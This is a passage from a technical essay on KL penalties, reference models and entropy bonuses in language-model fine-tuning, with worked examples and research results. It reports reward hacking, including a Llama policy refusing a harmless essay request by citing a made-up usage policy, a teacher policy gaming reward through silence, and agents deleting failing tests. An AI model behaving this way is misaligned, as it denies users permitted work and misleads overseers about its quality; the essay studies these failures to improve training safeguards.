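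Published KL coefficients don't transfer well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports human quality ratings for different coefficients in its appendix. Values of 0 and 2 both did poorly, and the best were around 0.01 to 0.02. Another team could copy 0.02 and get a much stronger or weaker penalty, depending on its reward model.

A KL coefficient that would be negligible for a one-word choice can still matter for a long reply, because log-probabilities add up over tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. At β = 0.02, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies a reply's odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. But if a 200-token reply with that advantage is less likely than another under the reference by an average of 0.25 nats per token, the reference's odds against it are also e⁵⁰, which cancels the reward advantage.

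### Choosing the reference model

Lambert notes that the reference is usually an instruction-tuned model but can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. An instruction-tuned reference pulls the policy toward the habits of whoever wrote the demonstrations. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, pulls it toward whatever was common in the training data. An earlier checkpoint pulls it toward behavior that a previous reward model scored highly, including any behavior that exploited that reward model's errors.

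Whether a KL penalty helps learning also depends on the quality of the reference model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) concludes from a theoretical analysis of planning tasks that the penalty preserves diversity and helps generalization if the base model is capable, but can hinder learning if it is weak. The paper uses this to explain why published results on the penalty seem to contradict each other.

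A team can penalize departure from more than one model, for example one tuned for medicine and one for general conversation. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact optimum, which is a weighted geometric mean of the references, tilted toward higher reward. Adding a second reference to broaden a model's behavior can therefore narrow it, because a reference that almost never produces a reply can nearly rule it out. Suppose one reference gives the warning half the time, the other gives it once in a thousand replies, and both have equal weight. The normalized geometric mean is 3 percent, while an ordinary average would be about 25 percent.

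**Resetting the reference.** Some teams periodically replace the reference with the current policy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, point to ProRL, a recipe for long training runs that used such resets to avoid the loss of performance from a fixed reference. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, the tilted formula implies that n periods at β are equivalent to one period at β/n. With a reward gap of 1, each period multiplies the odds of a warning by exp(1/β). At β = 1, the share of warnings goes from 10 percent to 23, 45, 69 and then 86 percent over four periods. A fixed reference would give the same final share at β = 0.25.

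DeepSeek's run for R1-Zero had 26 such periods. The policy probably didn't converge within each one, so dividing β by 26 overstates how much the resets loosened the penalty. But the β in the configuration file still understates how far the policy could drift, so anyone reviewing a run with resets also needs to know how many there were.

Setting β to zero removes the reference model from the objective, and with it the second reward. The starting model still influences the result, because training can reinforce only responses that the policy produces. Lambert cites research which found that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions close to the original policy even without a penalty, but no coefficient then controls the strength of that tendency.

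**A reference inside DPO.** Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of replies that people have ranked, without a separate reward model. Its configuration may not mention a KL penalty, but Lambert describes the tilted optimum as its starting point. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β · ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z

Z cancels when we compare two replies to the same prompt. The difference in reward depends only on how much the policy has raised the probability of one reply relative to the other, compared with the reference. DPO replaces the reward model's scores with this expression and fits the policy directly to the rankings.

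The reference affects the result just as it does under an explicit penalty. If labelers prefer the warning 73 percent of the time, the implied reward gap is 1. With β = 1 and a reference that gives the warning 10 percent of the time, the policy that best fits those rankings gives it 23 percent of the time. Someone who knew only how often labelers preferred the warning would probably not predict this.

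### A fixed coefficient or a fixed distance

In symbols, the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to hold the divergence near a target makes this adjustment at each update t:

e_t = clip((KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_(t+1) = β_t · (1 + 0.1 · e_t)

With a fixed β, the exchange rate between reward and KL is constant, and the policy's distance from the reference model depends on the reward. The controller instead adjusts β to hold that distance at a target. One advantage is that rescaling the reward no longer has a lasting effect. In the medication example, a target of 0.511 nats corresponds to giving warnings half the time. The controller settles at β = 0.455 if the reward gap is 1 and at β = 4.55 if the gap is 10, and the resulting policy is the same.

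The disadvantage appears when the reward gap is tiny. With a gap of 0.01, which could easily be noise in the reward model, the controller still lowers β until the policy has moved the full 0.511 nats, which happens at β = 0.00455. Since β can fall by at most 2 percent per update, the drop from 0.455 takes about 228 updates. In the log, β declines smoothly and the divergence ends on target. A fixed β of 0.455 would have left the share of warnings at about 10 percent. In a real run the controller averages the divergence over many prompts, so prompts with strong rewards can account for most of the target divergence. Still, a team that uses a controller decides how far the policy should move before knowing how much movement the reward justifies.

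A controller can also react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with an adaptive controller whose coefficient started at 0.05. Partway through, the reward began to fall because the policy had drifted so far that the penalty dominated the objective. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward but diverged much further from the reference model. The same reward model was used for both training and scoring, so the higher reward doesn't show that the model trained without KL control was better. According to Lambert, practice has since returned to a small fixed β or no penalty. Open-instruct, his example of a current codebase, uses a fixed value of 0.05.

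### Replies the reference never gives

If π_ref(y) is zero, the best policy also gives y zero probability, because no finite reward can make zero times exp(r/β) positive. The penalty would be infinite for any policy that gave y a positive probability. Fan's derivation assumes that the policy never gives a reply the reference rules out.

Language models almost never assign a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities cause nearly the same problem. Suppose a hospital wants its model to refer certain patients to a new poison line, and the reference model gives that reply once in a billion samples. To make the referral as likely as the usual answer, the reward gap must reach β · ln(10⁹), or about 20.7β. With β at 0.1, the gap is 2.07, which a reward model might well provide. But the optimizer learns only from replies it samples, and it would need about a billion attempts to sample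 the referral once. Training is therefore unlikely to find the reply even though the objective favors it. The usual remedy is to add demonstrations of the reply to supervised fine-tuning, so that both the starting policy and the reference give it more often.

Juneja and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every reply some probability, the best policy under a KL penalty does too. They value this as protection against collapse onto a few outputs. It also means that a finite penalty on a forbidden reply can make the reply rare but can't eliminate it. In the medication example at β = 0.1, about one reply in 2,450 still lacks the warning.

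### The term as written and the term as implemented

All these calculations assume that the code optimizes the penalty in the formula. In practice the code works with an estimate from sampled responses, and engineers can choose among several estimators. With δ = π_ref(y)/π(y), the common ones are:

- k1 = −ln δ
- k2 = ½ · (ln δ)²
- k3 = δ − 1 − ln δ

Suppose the policy is evenly split between the two replies, while the reference gives the bare answer 90 percent of the time. The true divergence is 0.511.

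| Estimator | Sampled bare answer | Sampled warning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.588 | 1.609 | 0.511 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.734 |
| k3 | 0.212 | 0.809 | 0.511 |

Both k1 and k3 are correct on average, but k3 varies less from sample to sample, so many engineers chose it. But Liu and colleagues point out that the optimizer uses the gradient rather than the estimate's value, and the gradient also depends on where the estimate enters the code. Engineers can subtract the estimate from the reward as a plain number, as PPO implementations usually do, or add it to the loss, the quantity that the optimizer minimizes, and differentiate through it. GRPO, the variant of PPO used to train DeepSeek-R1, puts k3 in the loss.

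Putting k1 in the loss can disable the penalty completely. The reference's log-probability doesn't depend on the parameters being trained, so it vanishes from the derivative. This leaves the gradient of ln π(y), which always averages to zero because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,300 mathematics prompts with β = 0.5. The training curves with k1 in the loss were almost indistinguishable from those with no penalty. An engineer watching such a run could easily miss the problem, since k1 still measures the divergence correctly.

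Putting k1 in the reward gives the intended gradient, and Liu and colleagues prove that putting k2 in the loss does too, provided that the samples come from the current policy. Putting k3 in the loss gives a different gradient. When the policy is 100 times as likely as the reference to produce a reply, the correct gradient has a coefficient of 4.6, while k3's is 0.99 and can never exceed 1. When the policy is a hundredth as likely to produce it, the correct coefficient is −4.6 and k3's is −99. So k3 in the loss does little to discourage replies that the reference rarely gives, but strongly pushes the policy to keep replies that the reference favors.

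Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, explain this by showing that k3 in the loss follows the gradient of the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), for each token. This swaps the two policies in the penalty and so changes the optimum. For the medication example, with the reference at 10 percent warnings, the best policies are:

| β | Warnings under the penalty as written | Warnings with k3 in the loss |
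|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 59% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 91% |

With the same reward, reference and β (0.1), the model omits the warning in 9 percent of replies under one implementation and in 0.04 percent under the other. An estimator that engineers picked for its low variance can therefore change behavior more than a deliberate change to β would.

The two directions can also behave differently during training. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both and found that raising β sharply reduced the divergence in the penalty's usual direction, while the forward divergence fell much more slowly. A policy can therefore look close to its reference on the usual plot after it has stopped giving some of the reference's answers.

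Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss by training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems. With k3 in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every β they tried. With k1 in the loss, some runs became unstable, probably because a gradient that averages zero still adds noise, and the stable runs performed about as well as runs without a penalty. The other two arrangements were stable, and k1 in the reward gave better final models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for the Qwen model was about 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on college science questions, which were outside the training domain. For the Llama model, the advantage was about 16 percent on mathematics and 4 percent on college science. All of these scores measure correct answers, so they don't show which arrangement better preserves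 warnings or any other conduct.

The same study also gives good evidence that the penalty stabilizes training. In large training systems, the policy often learns from samples produced by an older version of itself. In some of these runs, training failed without a penalty but stayed on track with the two stable arrangements. Even so, the penalty still shifts the best policy toward the reference.

A team can easily check its own code with the two-reply example, using a policy with two possible replies, fixed reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, rewards of 0 and 1 respectively, and β = 0.25. If training settles at 86 percent for the better reply, the code implements the penalty as written. A result near 78 percent suggests that the loss uses k3, and a result near 100 percent means the penalty isn't working. The check should use the same loss function as the real run, and it won't reveal errors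 that arise only with long replies or outdated samples.

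## Relying on a KL penalty for safety

Teams often rely on a KL penalty for safety as well as for stable training. They expect a policy that stays close to a trusted reference model to behave acceptably even where the reward is wrong. They are then using the penalty in place of a requirement on behavior, although it only limits how far the policy moves from the reference model.

### True reward under a penalty

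Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed an experiment that later researchers have often copied. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted, so they replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model, whose scores served as the true reward throughout training.

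The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score in reinforcement learning runs roughly followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at ln d = a/b − 1 and is back at its starting value at ln d = a/b. That second point has e times the d of the first, and so about 7.4 times the divergence. If the true reward peaks at 20 nats, the formula implies that the whole gain is gone by 148 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's verdicts as the true reward. DPO's built-in reference model did not prevent the decline.

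Gao and colleagues did most of their runs without a KL penalty. In a separate set, they varied the penalty's coefficient, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so the higher proxy score did not reflect a better policy. The penalty also made the gold score level off earlier, and its effect was like that of stopping the run early. The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

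Stopping near the peak still helps a lot if a team would otherwise have trained far past it. But the penalty only selects a point on the curve, and the team still has to know where the peak is. In these experiments, better proxies, which had more parameters or were trained on more comparisons, raised the peak.

A divergence that is safe for one optimization method may be unsafe for another. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest score, both improves and overoptimizes at much smaller divergences than reinforcement learning does. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the highest reward available at each divergence for a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to that limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. A divergence of 10 nats is therefore a poor measure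 of how strongly a policy has been optimized against its reward model.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent version of the gold-model experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored replies from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict those scores directly, and it agreed closely with the gold judge on held-out replies. They then used it to train Llama-3.1-8B, which learned to reward hack, meaning that it earned reward by exploiting errors in the scoring. The training judge's scores rose while the gold judge's scores eventually fell.

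The researchers repeated the run with KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policies hacked the reward in a similar way at all four coefficients and with no KL penalty.

The sweep doesn't rule out that a much larger coefficient would have helped. GRPO, the training algorithm, divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of sampled replies. A coefficient of 0.1 is therefore a loose penalty, because one standard deviation of reward is enough to offset the penalty for 10 nats of divergence. If the finding by Gao and colleagues carries over, though, a tighter penalty would also have cut short the useful part of training. The sweep also covered only one judge and one starting policy.

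In other runs, without a KL penalty, the same researchers used judges that reason before they score. The gold judge's scores now rose along with the training judge's, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the Llama policy had learned to refuse harmless requests, such as one for a 350-word essay on good habits. Its reply cited a made-up usage policy that banned the request and added a note praising the refusal. The gold judge gave such a reply the top score of 9, and rewriting the judge's instructions did not fix this. Even an independent score can therefore fail to reveal the failure that a team hopes its KL penalty will prevent.

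### Errors in the reward

The policy that best trades reward against divergence, called the tilted optimum, depends exponentially on the reward, and therefore on any error in it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the exact loss of true reward that results, and their formula contains the error as exp(error/β).

In the medication example, let the warning be truly better than the bare answer by 0.2, and let the reward model undervalue it by 0.5. The reward model then prefers the bare answer by 0.3. With a reference that gives each reply half the time, the best policies are:

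| β | Warnings with the true reward | Warnings with the faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 5% |

A strong KL penalty keeps the damage from an incorrect reward small, but it also suppresses most of the improvement that a correct reward would have brought, because the penalty doesn't distinguish the correct parts of the reward from the incorrect ones.

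Averaging several reward models can reduce the error itself. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that with more models, the result approaches what the true reward would have given, if the models' errors are independent and average to zero. The remaining gap shrinks with the square root of the number of models. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the models share, and models fine-tuned from the same base often share errors. If every labeler found warnings tedious, a hundred reward models trained on their rankings would probably all undervalue warnings.

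The damage also depends on how extreme the errors in the proxy reward can get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. It proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If the error is heavy-tailed but true quality is light-tailed, such a policy can be no better than the reference.

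A small calculation shows why. Take a rare, absurd reply to which the reward model gives a huge reward t. With a heavy tail, let the reference produce it with probability 1/t², and with a light tail, with probability e⁻ᵗ. The policy raises that probability to 1/t, which adds about 1 to the average reward in either case. The cost in divergence is very different:

| Reward t of the rare reply | Cost with a heavy tail | Cost with a light tail |
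|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.036 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.0008 nats | 1.00 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 nats | 1.00 nats |

With a heavy tail, the more extreme the error a policy exploits, the less divergence it needs for a given gain in proxy reward. With a light tail, the divergence needed never falls toward zero, and Kwa and colleagues prove in general that a small divergence then allows only a small gain in proxy reward. They also show, more encouragingly, that if error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true quality of the best policy grow without bound.

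Current reward models look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model, and the scores were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

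Light tails rule out the worst case, but ordinary reward hacking remains possible. In the sweep by Liu and colleagues, judge scores were capped at 9, so they had no heavy tail, but the policies still hacked them. The encouraging theorem about light tails assumes that errors are independent of true quality, and Kwa and colleagues concede that real errors seem to violate this. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does. The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies with a small KL divergence exist, but not that training would find one.

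### Closeness to an imitator

Even a policy that always stays near the reference model can be far from the people the team trusts. Most reference models are only imitators of those people, trained to predict what they write. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) show that a policy's KL divergence from the imitator can be small while its divergence from the people is infinite.

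In their two-line counterexample, put in medical terms, a trusted doctor never recommends a lethal dose, but a model trained to imitate the doctor does so once in a thousand replies. The policy copies the imitator exactly, so its KL divergence from the imitator is zero even though it sometimes recommends a lethal dose.

- KL(doctor ‖ imitator) = −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, and KL(policy ‖ imitator) = 0.
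- KL(policy ‖ doctor) is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what the doctor never does.

Two distributions can each have a small KL divergence from a third and still have a large divergence from each other, which can't happen with ordinary distances. Training an imitator makes only the divergence from the doctor to the imitator small. That divergence heavily penalizes the imitator for missing something the doctor does, but barely penalizes it for occasionally doing something the doctor never would.

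Reinforcement learning can then amplify the addition. If the reward favors the lethal dose, a policy allowed 1 nat of KL divergence from the reference can raise the dose's frequency from 0.1 percent to about 22 percent. In general, always doing something that the reference does with probability q requires a divergence of −ln q nats. A limit of 10 nats therefore lets a policy always do something that the reference does once in 22,000 replies, and a limit of 20 nats lets it always do something that the reference does once in 485 million.

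Better imitation may not close the gap. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that applies Bayes' rule to every computable hypothesis about its demonstrator and gives more prior weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis, there is a rival that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that the demonstrator will seek maximum reward. No data can separate the two, because the event isn't in the data, so the imitator can favor the original hypothesis only because its program is shorter.

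If describing the switch takes k extra bits, the rival keeps at least 2⁻ᵏ times the weight of the original. A policy that is certain to make the switch therefore adds at most about k bits of divergence, once, and can seek reward from then on with almost no further divergence. With k = 20, the rival has about a millionth of the weight, and the switch adds at most about 13.9 nats. The number k depends on how simple the reward and the new event are to describe. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that are still new, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

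No real model is an ideal Bayesian, so the researchers also ran an experiment. A policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral, a language model without instruction tuning, served as both the student and the reference. The policy earned a reward between 0 and 1 for the positive sentiment of each student reply. The researchers built a network that could not exceed a fixed divergence over the whole conversation, rather than using a penalty. The limit was 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

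With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and silent exchanges are so short that many fit into a 256-token conversation. The policy used much of its budget in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence because silence had become the pattern of the conversation. With 10 nats, the policy did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts and judged unmodified Mixtral the better teacher 89 percent of the time against the 20-nat policy and 85 percent against the 10-nat policy.

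The limit on divergence was strictly enforced, so a weak coefficient can't explain the result. However, the result doesn't confirm the whole theory. Silence is a simple behavior, but not because it maximizes reward, and that part of the argument matters most for a very capable model. The budgets were also generous by the rule above.

The researchers advise practitioners to track the total KL divergence rather than the divergence per token. A total of 20 nats spread over 256 tokens is less than 0.08 nats per token, which looks tiny on a plot. When they lengthened the conversation in the experiment and kept the total budget fixed, the divergence per token fell, but empty replies became no rarer with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20.

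Another proposed reference would give each action the lowest probability that any reasonably plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. If one plausible model gives the lethal dose zero probability, so does the reference. Where the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder becomes the probability that the system asks a human for help. Staying close to this reference does keep the system close to the demonstrator, as long as the correct model is among the plausible ones. Nobody yet knows a practical way to build it.

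### Small changes over a long task

A penalty on actions can also miss harm that builds up gradually. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which a policy chooses insulin doses. The true reward measures the patient's health, but the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, so its actions stay close to the reference's, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

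Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the policies' occupancy measures, which are the distributions of states and actions each policy reaches over the whole task. They mostly use χ² divergence instead of KL. If a policy visits some state 1,000 times as often as the reference does, KL depends on the logarithm of that ratio, 6.9, while χ² depends on roughly the ratio itself.

This choice comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the reference's own behavior, and measure gains in standard deviations of reward under the reference. Then

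true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

If the correlation r is 0.8 and the χ² divergence is 4, the proxy reward has to rise by more than 1.2 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any improvement in the true reward. The researchers prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a comparable guarantee. To use the formula, a team needs to estimate r, which it could do by asking experts to score a sample of the reference policy's outputs.

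They tested the idea in five environments. The table gives the median true reward of the finished policies over five runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL over actions | χ² over states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
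| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

This is good evidence that an ordinary KL penalty prevents disasters. Without a penalty, every policy ended up far worse than its reference, and with one, none did. In the glucose and pandemic environments, however, the ordinary penalty brought essentially no improvement over the reference, so the team might as well not have trained. (In the RLHF task each conversation has a single reply, so the two ways of measuring distance coincide and the last two columns differ only in the use of χ².)

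The RLHF row is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty had no benefit, because they compared policies at the same divergence, while this table compares finished runs. The run without a penalty had probably gone far past its peak true reward, so a penalty that works only like early stopping would produce the same row. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the best coefficient for each method by looking at the true reward, which a team with only a proxy can't do.

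Language models that work as agents take many actions per task, so they are closer to the glucose case than to a single reply. An agent that differs from its reference by an average of 0.01 nats per action differs by a total of 10 nats after 1,000 actions. By the earlier rule, that is enough for the agent to always do something that the reference does once in 22,000 tasks, such as deleting the tests that a program fails.

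### Harmful change and useful change

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of both the benefit and the drawback of a KL penalty. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. The researchers had in mind companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because a customer's data could unintentionally cause this problem.

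Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 legal questions with subtly harmful answers, then asked it general questions unrelated to law. A judge model rated 25.3 percent of the replies misaligned, compared with 0.1 percent before fine-tuning. Adding a KL penalty toward the original model during training, with a coefficient of 0.1, cut the rate to 2.2 percent. The penalty also cut the rate by at least 90 percent when the training data was insecure code, bad medical advice or bad security advice. The training was supervised, and the researchers computed the divergence on the training examples rather than on the model's own samples.

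To find out how the penalty affects learning on harmless tasks, they trained the same model on several. One was algebra with redefined operators, where a plus sign might stand for a different operation. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 percent accuracy on the easiest of these problems, but with the penalty the model got none right, the same as before training. On two harder levels, the penalty reduced accuracy from 34 percent to 1 percent and from 38 percent to 0. The penalty did no harm when the operators kept their usual meanings.

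Another task was answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model got none of the answers exactly right, so the researchers expected this task to be challenging too, but the penalty did not hurt performance. The table compares the penalty with the method the researchers recommend, which mixes selected safety data into the training set.

| After training | No defense | KL penalty | Selected safety data |
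|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned replies to general questions (legal training) | 25.3% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Incoherent replies to general questions (legal training) | 22.7% | 2.3% | 15.0% |
| Misaligned replies to legal questions (legal training) | 22.7% | 8.7% | 21.7% |
| Correct answers with redefined operators | 30.0% | 0.0% | 36.1% |
| Correct answers in Faroese | 41.6% | 44.6% | 40.3% |

A KL penalty is the same for harmful and useful changes if they shift the probabilities equally. Suppose the reference model gives each of two replies once in a thousand times. Training the model to always give either one produces a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, even if one is dangerous advice and the other is the right answer under a new rule. The penalty therefore discourages harmful replies only to the extent that they are improbable under the reference model, and it discourages equally improbable useful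 replies just as much.

This doesn't fully explain the Faroese result. One possible reason for it is that the Faroese answers are phrases from a passage given to the model, and copying a phrase may require less change than overriding a high-confidence interpretation of the plus sign. Kaczér and colleagues leave unresolved how much the penalty impedes realistic tasks.

Whether the drop from 22.7 to 8.7 percent in the table's third row is desirable depends on who is judging it. The researchers counted it against the penalty because they wanted customers to be able to train narrow behaviors, even somewhat bad ones. A law firm's clients would presumably welcome the drop. Choosing between the two defenses therefore requires a judgment about who should control the model's legal advice.

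With selected safety data, by contrast, someone chooses examples of the behavior to keep. From a general set of harmless requests and good answers, the researchers picked the answers to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. They removed refusals, which had made the trained models less coherent. Adding 5 percent more data was enough. None of the examples is about the plus sign, so they don't directly oppose a new meaning for it.

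In a larger model with 32 billion parameters, however, the KL penalty left fewer misaligned replies than using 5 percent of selected data did after three of the four kinds of harmful training. Most of these results come from single runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

A smaller test used reinforcement learning on school mathematics, with a model of 3 billion parameters and three runs per setting. Accuracy was 91 percent without a penalty, 88 percent at a coefficient of 0.1, 78 percent at 0.3 and 61 percent at 1.0. The model scored 66 percent before this training, so training with the strongest penalty made it slightly worse. Many teams would accept the three-point loss at 0.1 for a large gain in safety, but here they would have to find that coefficient by trial.

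### When the penalty is a reasonable safeguard

A KL penalty makes sense as one safeguard among several when the team has tested the reference model for the behavior they care about and wants only a modest change from it, such as a different tone for a customer-service model. It also suits fine-tuning on data that nobody has inspected, because it takes little compute and removed most of the broad damage in experiments by Kaczér and colleagues. It is less suitable for long agentic tasks, tasks that contradict what the reference model has learned, and reference models that nobody has tested.

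Several signs suggest that the penalty isn't protecting what the team thinks it is:

- The proxy reward keeps rising while a separate measure of quality stalls or falls. Because a policy can fool a second judge too, someone should also read the replies with the highest scores.
- Runs with different coefficients all fall on the same curve of true quality against divergence. The penalty is then only choosing where the run stops.
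- A few tokens or a few prompts account for most of the divergence, as in the silent teacher's first turns. The average hides this, so the team needs to look at the largest values.
- Replies become shorter, simpler or more alike although the divergence is on target.
- A harmless task improves without the penalty and not with it.
- The unwanted behavior appears soon after the penalty is gone. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little further training without a penalty brought broad misalignment back, so a customer's next round of fine-tuning could undo the protection.

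A divergence reading almost never shows that a behavior stays below a strict limit. If a hospital accepts a dangerous dose in at most 1 of 1,000 replies, and the reference model gives one in 1 of 10,000, the divergence would have to stay below 0.0014 nats per reply to guarantee the limit on its own. Ziegler and colleagues set their targets at 6 and 10 nats. The hospital would learn far more by counting dangerous doses in sampled replies. If 3,000 replies to representative questions contain none, the rate is below 1 in 1,000 with about 95 percent confidence. The team can also write a limit on that rate into the training objective.

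## Entropy bonuses and the spread of answers

Engineers use the same code to add an entropy bonus for two different purposes. When the purpose is exploration during training, the bonus is a stabilizer, and it doesn't matter if the finished model gives almost the same reply every time. Developers may also want the finished model's answers to vary on questions that people disagree about, and a bonus added for that purpose is a preference term.

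With an entropy bonus of coefficient c and no KL penalty, the best policy is

π*(y) = exp(r(y)/c) / Z

This is the earlier tilted optimum with a uniform reference and c in place of β, so the bonus always changes which policy is best. Whether that matters depends on the size of c and what the team wants from the finished model.

### Keeping the policy exploring

RLVR depends on varied answers during training. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If the answers are all alike, their rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the problem. *STARE* (2026) describes entropy collapse as a common outcome of GRPO-style training. Entropy falls quickly, the answers in each group become similar, and further steps stop helping. Sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities, only delays the collapse.

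*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, by which time it had stopped exploring. This happened through a feedback loop in which training reinforces the answers that earn reward, concentrating probability on them and leaving fewer alternatives to try.

An entropy bonus is only one of the things that affect entropy during training. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, with random rewards, PPO's upper clipping limit lowers entropy and its lower limit raises it. It also reports that tuning these limits controls entropy in real mathematics training. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists other proposed causes of collapse, including model architecture, and warns that entropy bonuses can make optimization unstable.

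A team that watches only total entropy can easily misjudge a run. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six RLVR methods. One method drove entropy almost to zero in the first quarter of training, yet its models solved 61 and 71 percent of a set of competition problems. Among the smaller models, the method with the best average accuracy finished with some of the lowest entropy.

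Yu and colleagues explain this by splitting the entropy of complete answers into parts. If p is the share of correct answers and h(p) is the entropy of the split between correct and wrong, then

H = h(p) + p · H(correct answers) + (1 − p) · H(wrong answers)

Suppose a model gets a problem wrong half the time, giving each of eight wrong answers equally often, and gets it right the other half, using each of two correct methods equally often.

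| | Total entropy |
|---|---|
| At the start | 2.08 |
| All errors gone, both methods kept | 0.69 |
| Errors unchanged, one correct method lost | 1.73 |

The large drop is entirely an improvement, but the small one is a loss. In the experiments, wrong answers had higher entropy per token than correct ones in all 12 trained models, so some of the lost entropy probably came from errors disappearing. But every trained model that could be assessed had also lost some variety in its correct methods. Each model was trained only once, so the comparisons between training methods are weaker evidence than this general pattern.

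Losing correct methods matters if users can make several attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that RLVR often raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds but lowers the chance that at least one of many does. A team that plans to sample a hundred proofs and check them all therefore needs the finished model to produce varied answers, even though the team only wants correct ones.

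### Telling which use a run makes of the bonus

The size of the coefficient c is a good first clue to whether an entropy bonus is a stabilizer or a value-laden constraint. If 70 percent of people prefer one answer and 30 percent another, the reward gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. With c at 0.001, the best policy favors the majority's answer by a factor of e⁸⁴⁷, so the bonus can't keep the minority's answer available. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses entropy to make finished models more varied, and notes that exploration bonuses tend to be orders of magnitude smaller than the one it uses.

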